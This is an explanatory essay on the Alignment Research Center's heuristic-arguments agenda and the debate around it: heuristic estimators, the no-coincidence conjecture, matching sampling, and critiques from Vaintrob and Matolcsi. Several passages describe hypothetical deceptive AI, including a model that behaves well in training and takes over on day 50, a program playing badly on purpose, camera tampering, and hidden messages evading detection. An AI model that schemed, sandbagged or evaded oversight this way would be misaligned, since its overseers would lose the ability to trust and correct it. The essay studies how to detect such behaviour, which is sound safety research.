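# The debate over ARC's heuristic-arguments program

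## What ARC is trying to build and its case for it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit research organization in Berkeley, California. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account. It works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want of them. ARC describes its current research as theory about how to produce "formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior". ARC is unrelated to the ARC-AGI benchmark, and its former team ARC Evals is now a separate organization called METR.

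A neural network computes its outputs through a long chain of arithmetic. Training repeatedly adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs score well on examples. Nobody writes down the resulting algorithm, so developers find out what a network does mainly by running it on many inputs. This works badly for failures too rare to turn up, for inputs unlike any they have tried, and for answers that look right but are produced in an unexpected way. Mechanistic interpretability, the field closest to ARC's, tries to work out the algorithms inside a network, usually in terms people can follow. ARC does not require that people be able to follow its explanations. It wants them written in a formal language for another program to use, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows that an explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network. ARC therefore needs a definition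 of "explanation" that does not depend on anyone feeling they have understood, and it looks for one in a kind of guesswork that mathematicians already do.

### Guesses that arguments can revise

One whole number in four is divisible by 4, and one in six is divisible by 6. Someone who knows nothing about how these facts are related will guess that 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 of whole numbers are divisible by both. Then a friend points out that multiples of 4 and multiples of 6 are all even. Half of all whole numbers are even, and among the even ones, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6. The new guess is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, which is exactly right, because the numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 12. The revision still relies on a guess that the two properties are independent among even numbers, which happens to be correct.

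The presumption of independence is the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until an argument connects them. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) made it the core of what they call a heuristic argument, which gives a best estimate of a mathematical quantity without proving it and can be revised by further arguments. They did not present the rule as new, since the mathematician Terence Tao had spelled it out in 2012. Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so the presumption gives roughly N/ln²N such pairs below N. Known corrections (for example, if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime) raise the estimate by about 30 percent. The same reasoning predicts many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone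 points out that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A heuristic argument can therefore assign a probability of 100 percent to a false claim, because that probability accounts for chance but not for the possibility that someone will find a further argument.

Mathematicians do this informally and mostly agree on when it is legitimate. ARC wants a program that does it, modeled on the proof checker, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. ARC's program, called a heuristic estimator, takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π and returns a number, written G(X|π). In the divisibility example, G returns 1/24 when π is empty and 1/12 when π contains the remark about even numbers. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, who introduced this notation, gives a longer example,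 which is to add up the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on to √120. With no arguments, the estimator counts each digit as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and returns 90. Given a proof that the first digit is 5, it returns 90.5. Given proofs for all twenty digits, it returns 78, the true sum. The estimator does not search for arguments itself, so its estimates are only as good as the arguments it is given.

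In 2022 Christiano and colleagues asked six things of such an estimator:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up, so that the estimate for aX + bY is a times the estimate for X plus b times the estimate for Y.
- A proof that X is at least zero can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate from going negative, whatever other arguments come in.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
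- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If the arguments give no reason to connect X and Y, the estimate for XY is the product of the separate estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they could state two of them (the ones about irrelevance and independence) only informally.

Estimating how often a circuit of logic gates outputs 1 on random input proved difficult even for small circuits. Treating every gate as independent gives 30/64 for one tiny circuit whose true answer is 2/8, because two of its gates share an input. A more elaborate method accepts advice about which correlations to track, but it sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. The larger open problem was to find an estimator that accepts the arguments mathematicians find convincing without also accepting spurious ones. ARC had no general definition of "spurious", and whether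 any estimator could do this became one of the main points of the later dispute.

### Why expect an explanation at all

An estimator is of little use for neural networks if their behavior has no explanation for it to take as input. ARC relies on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the no-coincidence principle, that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC extends this principle to computation and conjectures that every surprising mathematical or computational fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact.

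The limit matters because one can always "explain" why a circuit outputs 1 on every input by checking every input. With n input bits, that takes 2ⁿ steps, and each seems to work out by luck, so the pattern is still unexplained. ARC needs the principle to hold without exceptions for its method to work in the worst case, and Jacob Hilton wrote in ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* that counterexamples could be obstacles to the approach.

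The evidence comes from the history of mathematics. The presumption of independence predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, though very sparse ones. A search up to a million finds none. Christiano and colleagues put the odds of that happening by chance at about 5 percent, which is suspicious but not conclusive. The equation has no solutions because a formula turns any solution into a larger one, every large solution arises from smaller ones in this way, and there are no small ones to start from. In another example, Chebyshev observed in 1853 that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1, and an explanation was found decades later. If primes and their powers together split evenly, the primes alone must lean toward 3, because the squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1.

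The authors also sampled from 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. That estimate deserves less weight than the worked cases because, as they acknowledged, they judged the arguments themselves and hoped to find them convincing. They also named a possible exception, the consistency of strong axiom systems, where it is hard even to say what an explanation would be.

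ARC seeks heuristic arguments rather than proofs because a proof has to rule out every correlation anyone might ever find, while a heuristic argument only has to account for the ones found so far. Christiano and colleagues give the example of balls bouncing around a frictionless table. Treating the balls as independent quickly gives a sensible estimate of how they spread out. But the estimate would be badly wrong for a physical system in which something like life evolved, so proving that it holds would require showing that life is rare in that system. For neural networks, they doubted that anyone has a right to expect proofs "even for very simple properties of very small models". ARC values a proof for identifying the structure responsible for a result, not for its certainty, and it thinks a heuristic argument can identify that structure too.

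### From explanation to training

Mike Winer, a physicist at ARC, lays out the current plan in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview written from his own point of view. It goes roughly like this:

1. While the network is training, a second process watches and records structure as it enters the weights.
2. That record becomes advice, extra information π that goes to an estimator of the network's behavior.
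3. The estimator combines the advice with a description of the inputs the network will meet, including inputs outside the training data, and estimates something that matters for safety, such as the probability of a catastrophic action.
4. Training then adjusts the weights to push that estimate down.

The method has to track a network during training because the finished weights might not reveal how the network works. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could end up in that state, a method that examined only the finished network would fail, but one that tracked the structure as it formed might still work.

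ARC has two uses in mind for the explanations. One is low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model would produce an output too rare to turn up in samples. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and an explanation of the network shows that the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million. The probability that all three hold is then 10⁻¹⁸. Finding that figure by running the network and counting would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million, as *Competing with sampling* points out. Such estimates could also help with training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a dangerous event so rare that ordinary training never samples it and so never corrects for it. Training against an estimate calculated from the weights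 could account for the event before it ever happened.

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging cases where a model's output looks normal but arose for an unusual reason. The standard example comes from ARC's earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check. In the example, a model predicts what cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a robber swaps it for a fake or tampers with the cameras, and the model correctly predicts that the picture will not change, a person who sees only the predicted picture cannot detect the theft. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the explanation π for the steady picture in the training data, which is roughly that light keeps reflecting off an undisturbed arrangement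 of atoms. The next step is to check whether π still accounts for the new prediction, which it would not after a theft.

ARC hopes that the same test would catch deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training only because doing so temporarily serves some other goal. Daniel Filan, interviewing Mark Xu of ARC, described an AI that checks the date each morning and plans to take over on day 50, after training has ended. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behavior in training must include the step "this check always comes out the same way". On day 50 that step would fail, and the failure would be detectable even if nobody could foresee the resulting harm. He granted that a harmless change, such as a new calendar year, might also be flagged. Work on anomaly detection has mostly been set aside for now, and Winer writes that he cannot say how it would work.

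Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he reduces the plan to two bets. One is the no-coincidence principle, that all computational phenomena have good explanations. When a simulation of billiard balls gives a surprising result, he says, people have in essentially every case managed to work out why. By contrast, he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random math problems correctly, but no one can derive that rate from its weights. He thinks such a network differs from the billiard balls only in size and complexity.

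The other bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians find phenomena by hand and explain them by hand, so perhaps gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training, can be used to find both far more complicated phenomena and their explanations. The analogy leaves a lot open, since the phenomena mathematicians found by hand were presumably small enough to explain by hand. Christiano calls this bet much the riskier of the two. He takes it anyway because today's alignment methods may fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman (he guesses a 20 to 30 percent chance), and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

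### The matching sampling principle

For years the program had no clear test, because it is hard to score whether something counts as an explanation. In 2025 ARC reorganized its work around a question with a numerical answer: can an estimate worked out from a network's weights be as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computation?

ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures that mechanistic estimates can do at least as well as random sampling with the same compute. Averaging k random runs takes k times the compute of a single run and leaves a squared error of about the variance of the output divided by k. The principle says that for any architecture (the layout of a network, before its weights are filled in), some mechanistic estimate matches or beats this, on average over random networks with that architecture. A trained network is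 far from random, so the estimator needs advice, meaning extra information about that network. A stronger version, "train and explain", adds that for any training procedure, another procedure can find the advice with about the same compute. Training would then take about twice as much compute, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC's working rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a default argument puts a network's average output at 0, and the network returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator that has checked the same hundred inputs, out of 2ⁿ, returns 100/2ⁿ, because it adjusts the default only for the inputs it has checked. ARC believes that if the network returns 1 on every input, there is a short explanation of why, and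 the estimator may return 1 only when it is given that explanation. The rule is deliberately strict because a deceptive model is one whose unseen behavior differs from what it has shown.

It is not obvious that such a strict method could keep up with sampling. ARC's intuition comes from cases like a circuit with 100 input bits that should output 1 half the time but does so 49 percent of the time. Sampling detects the gap after about 10,000 runs. But a gap that large cannot be chance, so something in the circuit must produce it. Some gates may share inputs, in which case the advice can include that fact. Or only ten of the bits may matter, and the circuit may output 0 for slightly more than half of their 1,024 combinations. The advice can then list the ten bits, and the estimator can check every combination. Either way, the estimator does no worse than sampling. ARC expects it to do much better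 on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained networks.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses a chess example to show how much the conjecture claims. If the conjecture is true, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of their strategies. The paper reports ARC's success with simple networks whose weights are random, but ARC has yet to do the same for trained networks. Still, the conjecture can be tested on any given architecture, which was not possible with the 2022 version.

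### The people in the dispute

Most of the debate has taken place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where AI safety researchers publish and criticize each other's work. The best-known critics have worked at ARC. David Matolcsi was on staff from October 2023 to January 2025 and later published his objections in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician, did a three-month work trial there in spring 2024. He left unconvinced by the basic idea but has since withdrawn part of that judgment.

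On ARC's side, Hilton is vice president of research. Winer wrote the 2026 overview partly because he thought Hilton's earlier overview and Matolcsi's critique were both out of date. Christiano had left ARC by April 2024 and was away for much of the dispute. According to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview, he had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, where he invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, and he later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026, a month after he returned to ARC, he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was also joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

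## Whether explanation can be formalized, and the dispute with mechanistic interpretability

Hilton's overview of ARC's research is a set of diagrams in which every hoped-for use depends on heuristic explanations. In October 2024, a few months after his work trial, Vaintrob left a long comment on it. He thought ARC was right to study when one can treat part of a system as noise, or two parts as unrelated, but he saw no strong evidence that this study could be the basis for a general theory of interpretability.

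Vaintrob compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from cellular automata, grids of cells that update by simple rules. Wolfram can draw the same sort of diagram, with automata at the root and great scientific advances growing out of them. Such a diagram shows what would follow if the idea worked, but gives no reason to think it does. Vaintrob also had the more practical complaint that ARC had no guess about which independence assumption describes how image networks handle the random texture of a cat's fur. He thought a healthy field should have a few guesses.

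Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read, and he did not claim to rebut it fully. He separated four versions of "heuristic explanation", each narrower than the one before:

- The explanation is mathematical, not a story in words. Hilton was comfortable defending this.
- It also fits an information-based idea of what makes an explanation valid. ARC's example is "surprise accounting", which adds up how much an explanation assumes and how much it leaves unexplained. Hilton called this quite promising.
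- It is loosely based on independence assumptions. He thought this a reasonable best guess that ARC should not be wedded to.
- It has specific formal properties, like the ones ARC looked for in *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations*. He thought this was probably too specific and that ARC had spent too much time on it.

The narrowest version is close to what ARC set out to build in 2022, so Hilton was giving up quite a lot.

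Hilton still preferred mathematics to what Vaintrob called "story-centric" methods. An advanced AI will have concepts that people have no words for, and current models may already have some. Hilton expected more from experimental work overall, but experimental methods may share assumptions about today's models, and if those turn out false, the methods will fail together. He wanted some theoretical work as a hedge, and it is hard to do theory about stories. He answered the objection that networks are too messy for a single theory by arguing that the same reasoning would have ruled out gradient descent, a simple procedure that produces very complicated networks. Perhaps an equally simple procedure can find the explanations. The analogy is incomplete, though, because gradient descent has a score to improve and ARC lacked one for explanations.

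Vaintrob agreed that the theory should be mathematical but disagreed about where the mathematics should come from. Physicists developed modern field theory after noticing that some quite different physical systems behave alike, and then working out which class of systems does this. If they had started by trying to analyze magnets in general, he argued, they would have ended up in Wolfram's position. He also challenged the worst-case reasoning behind ARC's approach, in which a theorist may refuse to assume anything about real networks because training could push a network to violate the assumption. Vaintrob replied that the best assumptions in physics survive small disturbances, and that a system can escape them only through a large and noticeable change. A theory can therefore make some assumptions and still be robust. This argument helps only if a deceptive network is a small disturbance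 of an ordinary one, and neither man had evidence about that.

### What interpretability has achieved

Hilton also argued that mechanistic interpretability had done little to justify its lead. It had rarely beaten simpler methods on practical tasks, so he considered it unproven, along with ARC's own approach and every other alignment method that AI companies were not already using. Vaintrob thought this was the wrong test, because it would deny Darwin credit until somebody used his theory to breed better crops. He would ask whether researchers had learned anything about how networks work. His main example was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

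Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, answered that this was hardly a discovery. He argued that one could have guessed, without looking inside a model, that a neuron represents more than one thing and that a network represents more things than it has dimensions. If anything, he thought, interpretability researchers had raised the idea that each neuron might represent a single thing.

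Vaintrob then turned to sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. People find these entries easier to interpret than the output of principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which the activity varies most. This surprised Vaintrob, who took it as evidence that a model's features are sparse, with each one inactive on most inputs. Greenblatt replied that each entry covers a tiny fraction of what the model does, and that principal component analysis might explain more of the model in a limited time. He added that human-written explanations based on either method account for almost none of the model's performance. Vaintrob accepted this and kept the narrower claim that enforcing sparsity makes features easier to interpret.

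Greenblatt's point supports Hilton's doubts, because understanding each piece is not enough to explain the whole. But it doesn't show that ARC's mathematics would do better.

The two sides also disagreed about how ARC's program relates to compact proofs, a middle path between their approaches. Jason Gross and colleagues used the weights of small networks to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Understanding a network better let them write a shorter proof. ARC presents heuristic explanations as a relaxation of this sort of proof. Vaintrob saw no defensible link between the two. He thought relaxing Gross's proofs leads to ordinary interpretability, because someone has to interpret the network before better independence assumptions can be used to measure how good the interpretation is. Hilton replied that their positions were not far apart. ARC was already trying to turn informal accounts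 of toy networks, such as one that picks the largest of several numbers, into semi-formal explanations.

By August 2026, Christiano was describing ARC as a competitor within interpretability. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that the most ambitious interpretability research, the kind meant to be strong enough to train against, is quite similar to ARC's agenda. He thinks ARC's version is significantly more likely to succeed, though he calls this view biased and says both are extremely hard.

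### Explanations nobody reads

A reader of that post asked Christiano what an explanation of a chess program would look like, and whether anyone could find the rules of chess in it. He answered that someone could use it to predict wins without playing the games, but could find the rules in it only if they already had a precise question whose answer was the rules. It could not teach a person chess, because its definition makes no reference to people.

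The reader then asked how such an explanation could be used to detect a program that had decided to play badly. Christiano replied that the predicted chance of winning would fall in the games where the program was not trying, because any adequate explanation has to include the mechanism by which trying leads to wins. The output would not describe this in terms of trying, since "the word 'trying' will never appear" in it. He would handle an attempted takeover the same way, by asking for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated, which should jump when the attempt begins. If the AI could fool the investigators too, one might ask what they would find after shutting down every AI. Christiano thinks answers to questions like this would provide most of what ARC wants, though he calls the method far from bulletproof.

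So people must be able to understand the question, even if they can't read the explanation. Another reader objected that a model's internals can't determine which differences in its computation matter for alignment, because that depends on what people meant and on what happens in the world. ARC's method does leave that choice to whoever writes the question. A readable explanation has an advantage here, because people can learn things from it that they had not thought to ask about.

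Mathematicians have begun to accept arguments that nobody reads in full. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof was about 17 million lines of code, and two organizations that maintain the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day. ARC would like software to check arguments that fall short of proof in the same way, without anyone having to read them in full. But proof checkers rely on a definition of a valid step that logicians settled long ago, and nobody has settled one for heuristic arguments.

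### Vaintrob changes his mind

In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025), Vaintrob took back part of his criticism. At ARC he had come to think the program was a motte-and-bailey, meaning that its defenders advance a bold claim and retreat to a modest one under attack. The modest claim was that simple independence assumptions work surprisingly well, both in mathematics and in statistical models of the world. The bold claim was that a single formal language could contain both statistical guesses and logical proofs. He thought examples like twin primes involved both statistics and logic without unifying them. He wrote that DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but that this does not mean one grand theory combines chemistry and information.

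A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed his mind by showing him what the no-coincidence principle was for. Suppose a circuit reads a long string of bits, outputs five, and never outputs 00000. A random function would almost certainly output 00000 on some input, so there should be a reason this circuit never does. The reason could be logical, such as a last step that sets the final bit to 1. It could also be statistical. If the final bit depends on only three input bits, a random rule would give 1 in all eight cases with probability 1/256. A complete list of possible reasons has to include both kinds.

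On this reading, to explain a circuit is to describe a narrower class of circuits in which its surprising property is no longer surprising. Some reasons for such a property can be very deep. Vaintrob imagined a circuit that always outputs 0 because part of it checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis and the hypothesis is true. When he wrote, nobody knew whether that reason was valid, but it is now known to be.

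He withdrew the charge that ARC's question made no sense, though whether ARC can answer it remains open. He still thought that ARC lacked results exciting enough to show the field is productive, that twin primes were largely a red herring, and that heuristic arguments would be little use against cryptographically hard deception, such as messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. He wanted fewer universal questions and more experiments on particular systems.

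### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The claim that every coincidence has a reason is hard to debate because "coincidence" and "reason" are both vague. In 2023 ARC therefore wrote a version precise enough to be disproved, which Eric Neyman published in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. A circuit C that takes and returns 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

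A circuit that behaves like a random shuffle would be extremely unlikely to have property P. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ, or roughly e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, there are about a million such inputs, about a thousand of them would be expected to produce such an output, and the probability that none does is near 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. This probability shrinks so fast as n grows that chance should not produce even one example among all circuits of reasonable size. Yet some circuits do have property P. It is clear from the structure of a circuit that flips every bit, for example, that it has P because it turns the final zeros into ones.

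The conjecture is that a fast program V exists which takes a circuit C and a piece of advice π, and which meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some reasonably short π makes V accept.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that V's running time and π's length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. V corresponds to a proof checker, and π is the heuristic argument.

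If the conjecture required 100 percent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does Neyman. V's task is easier at 99 percent because it can accept any circuit whose structure might plausibly lead to P. For example, a circuit that ignores its first n bits and scrambles the rest has about a 1/e, or 37 percent, chance of having property P, and V can accept it without determining whether it does.

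ARC reached this version after several attempts. In the first, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input, but V could handle that by trying a few random inputs, without an explanation. ARC also tried counting triangles in random networks of points and lines. The principle was true there for an uninteresting reason, and Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons.

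There is only a little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments, small reversible circuits with property P had very obvious structure. Vaintrob understood that Matolcsi had sampled many circuits by brute force and found that simple surprising properties usually had explanations. However, one would expect explanations to be easy in small circuits. In the comments under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proves that under one extra assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. If that assumption holds, the conjecture is a riskier claim than its modest 99 percent figure makes it appear.

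Some readers objected that mathematics has many patterns that hold for a long time and then break. ARC answers that anyone who checks a thousand facts should expect a one-in-a-thousand coincidence, and that a coincidence needs a reason only if it is too unlikely to expect from a search of that size. A harder objection is that even a proof of the conjecture would not imply anything about trained networks. Neyman concedes that V might also work by some trick unrelated to explanation. A disproof could do more damage, and he writes that it might cause ARC to lose faith that networks are explainable and to change direction.

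### Hadamard matrices

Matolcsi accepts that many famous conjectures have short heuristic arguments even if their proofs are very long. His main example is the twin prime conjecture, which was still open as of September 3, 2026. That day, OpenAI's GPT-6 lowered the known upper bound on the smallest gap that recurs infinitely often between primes to 186, according to 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026). The bound had been 246 until the end of August, and the conjecture requires 2. The Riemann hypothesis also fits the pattern. It implies that numbers with an even number of prime factors and numbers with an odd number balance out about as well as heads and tails in coin tosses. That guess can be stated in one line, while the proof took millions of lines.

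In both cases, though, the default guess already gives the expected answer. The Hadamard conjecture is a harder case for ARC. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. If one treats the pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of such grids of size 100 is far below one. Yet mathematicians have built one of that size, and many of other sizes. Because each comes from a known construction, those sizes don't count against ARC's view, but the constructions do not cover every size.

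Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the full conjecture to be true, but Matolcsi reports that people at ARC looked for a simple argument for it and could not find one. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. He finds this an awkward belief to build an alignment program on. A counterexample would resolve this difficulty for ARC, but a long proof would not, because ARC's claim is about short explanations. Matolcsi also doubts that some proven results, such as Jacobi's formula for counting the ways to write a number as a sum of four squares, have explanations as simple as their statements, though nobody can measure this without a formal language for explanations.

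### Unprovable truths and scrambled programs

Vaintrob's objection from logic is more general. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A circuit could behave as it does because one of those statements is true, in which case no proof could explain its behavior. Vaintrob concludes that the principle in its most ambitious form is "dead in the water". But ARC never asked for proofs, and a commenter who had worked there drew nearly the opposite lesson from incompleteness, that one should want something weaker than proof. Neyman expects that his conjecture, if true, is impossible to prove or disprove from the standard axioms, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck.

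Vaintrob considers cryptography the lesser problem in theory but probably the more important one in practice. A program's behavior can have a good explanation that nobody can find without a secret key. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer responds with ARC's plan to track the network as it trains. Whenever the network learns something, such as a fact of chemistry or a rule of thumb about Go, the advice should come to include it too. A dangerous plan that relied on something people do not know would then still raise the estimate of catastrophe. When people ask whether this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest, Winer says that is very loosely correct.

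The answer works only if someone observed the model's training. Matolcsi points out that a company might keep building on an old base model whose training ARC never saw. He understood ARC's position to be that this could make the plan fail, and that the company might have to train a new model from scratch.

ARC also has to decide what to write down while it watches. Winer's best guess is some form of compression. The game-playing network AlphaZero learned without any human games, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed is in principle a complete description of it. But running this program means repeating the whole training. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. The aim is to describe a class of networks in which the network's unusual weights would be typical, which is close to Vaintrob's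 idea of explaining a circuit. Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked. He says ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

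## Whether the explanations would work on real AI systems

Matolcsi's main objections would apply even if ARC settled what counts as an explanation and could find one for a small network. A real AI system learns from data about the world, uses tools and deals with people, and he doubts that ARC's explanations could handle any of that. He published his objections as three posts in 2025, with ARC's support, and ARC pointed readers of its blog to them. He compares the plan to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another lays the road in New York, though for the most part he does not argue that the plan is impossible.

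### Facts with no explanation inside the model

The early language model GPT-2 continues the word "Barack" with "Obama" because American voters elected a man of that name in 2008. That election and the history behind it happened outside the network. Matolcsi calls the pairing of the two names an empirical regularity, meaning a fact that the model learned from data and that nothing inside the model explains, so ARC's explanations would have to take it as given.

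If an explanation may take patterns observed in testing as given, it may also take as given that the model behaves nicely when asked to. The explanation will then fit an honest model and a deceptive one equally well, so ARC will learn nothing about which one it has.

When Matolcsi worked at ARC, the plan was to have a search procedure distinguish the two cases, rather than draw the line by hand. The search would build the explanation piece by piece, guided by a score for explanation quality, with a budget equal to some percentage of the compute used for training. This creates the problem of capacity allocation, which is deciding which facts to use the limited budget on. The score would have to not reward breaking down "Obama", but reward breaking niceness down into "the AI wants power" and "pretending to be nice in testing helps it get power", if that is how the AI actually reasons.

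Matolcsi illustrates how this could go wrong with a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the law of gravity that connects them. By most standards, an explanation of the model's behavior would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. A score that rewards this would lead the search to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned. Such work could take an unlimited amount of compute, and the budget might run out before the search reached anything to do with deception.

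Explaining only the model's own thinking, and not its picture of the world, would not help much. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can separate the two. He also expects an AI's psychology, like a human's, to be full of things the AI cannot explain, and a search could waste its budget on those too. The score would therefore have to favor what the AI understands, but he is not sure that this distinction is meaningful. It is certainly meaningless for the tiny networks ARC was studying, which pick the second-largest number from a list.

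ARC hoped that a catastrophe detector would help direct the search. The detector could be a weaker model that people trust. Given a very long time to think, it might judge reliably whether an action is catastrophic, though it would be too slow to check every action. One could treat the AI and the detector as a single system, ask why that system rarely reports a catastrophe, and work backward to the parts of the AI that matter. Matolcsi knew of no way to work backward like this. His second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, describes a chess example that he thinks is hopeless. The slow, trusted program searches through all the possible continuations, and the fast one is a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine which parts of the network would correspond to which parts of the slow program's search.

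### Tools, other people and their goals

An AI that solves problems by running Python code succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works. If it searches the web, its success also depends on what the web contains. An explanation drawn from the AI's weights cannot contain all of this, so people at ARC concluded that it should contain as much as the AI has learned. Matolcsi thought this left it unclear what was being explained. ARC wants to explain why the AI actually succeeds, but an explanation limited to what the AI has learned seems to cover only why the AI expects to succeed.

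A related worry is that explaining an outcome by someone's goals may not show how they achieved it. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, and few customers could explain it in more detail. An AI's explanation of the world will need steps like this. But "the AI is competent and its goal is for the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guarded the diamond or tampered with the cameras. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to guard the diamond. Matolcsi never learned which explanations of this kind ARC would accept.

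ARC also needs to record structure from the start of training, when a language model is only learning to predict text and has not yet been given a task such as guarding a vault. ARC would therefore have to explain why the model predicts text well, in a form that could later become an explanation of any particular behavior. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory, since the model's own general abilities adapt to particular tasks with little further training, but he finds the prospect daunting.

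### How ARC's answer changed

Hilton first replied, in 2025, by defending a smaller goal. He thought the best case for ARC was a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi asked what such a framework could do if it didn't handle empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid them, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. He still wanted to work out explanations first, since that should make the problem of regularities more concrete, but he agreed to give both some attention in parallel.

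One reader suggested avoiding the problem by making everything formal, with one neural network generating the inputs from random numbers and another defining what counts as a catastrophe. But the network generating the inputs must have learned from real data, so ARC would face the same regularities when it tried to explain that network. The reader came to agree.

Another commenter argued that training already solves the problem of what a model should memorize and what it should derive. Without being told to, a language model memorizes "Barack Obama" but derives falling apples and falling pears from something more general, because doing so lowers its error during training. The commenter suggested that optimizing a score for explanations might lead to the same choices. An explanation would then take as given only what the model itself memorizes, which would not include deception. Matolcsi was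 not persuaded, because training finds a useful picture of the world by improving predictions, while explaining the model's scheming need not improve performance or make anything simpler. He saw no reason to expect a search for explanations to reliably explain scheming while ignoring countless other facts that are equally irrelevant to performance.

In 2026 someone "back at ARC", apparently Christiano, returned to the thread with a different answer. He wrote that in 2025 ARC had expected to treat even some logical facts as inexplicable, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. He agreed that this was alarming, because one could then treat the model's honesty the same way. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, including how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning.

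This relies on a change to the estimator. In place of a single G(X|π), ARC now imagines a family G_m(X|π), where m is the amount of compute the estimator may use:

- If X is a random quantity, such as the average output of a network with random weights, the advice π can be empty, and the estimate improves as m grows.
- If X comes from a trained network with a trillion parameters, π should also have roughly a trillion parameters. It should describe the structure the network learned well enough to answer typical questions about it.
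- If someone asks a very specific question that takes n bits to state, the estimator may need up to about n more bits of advice.

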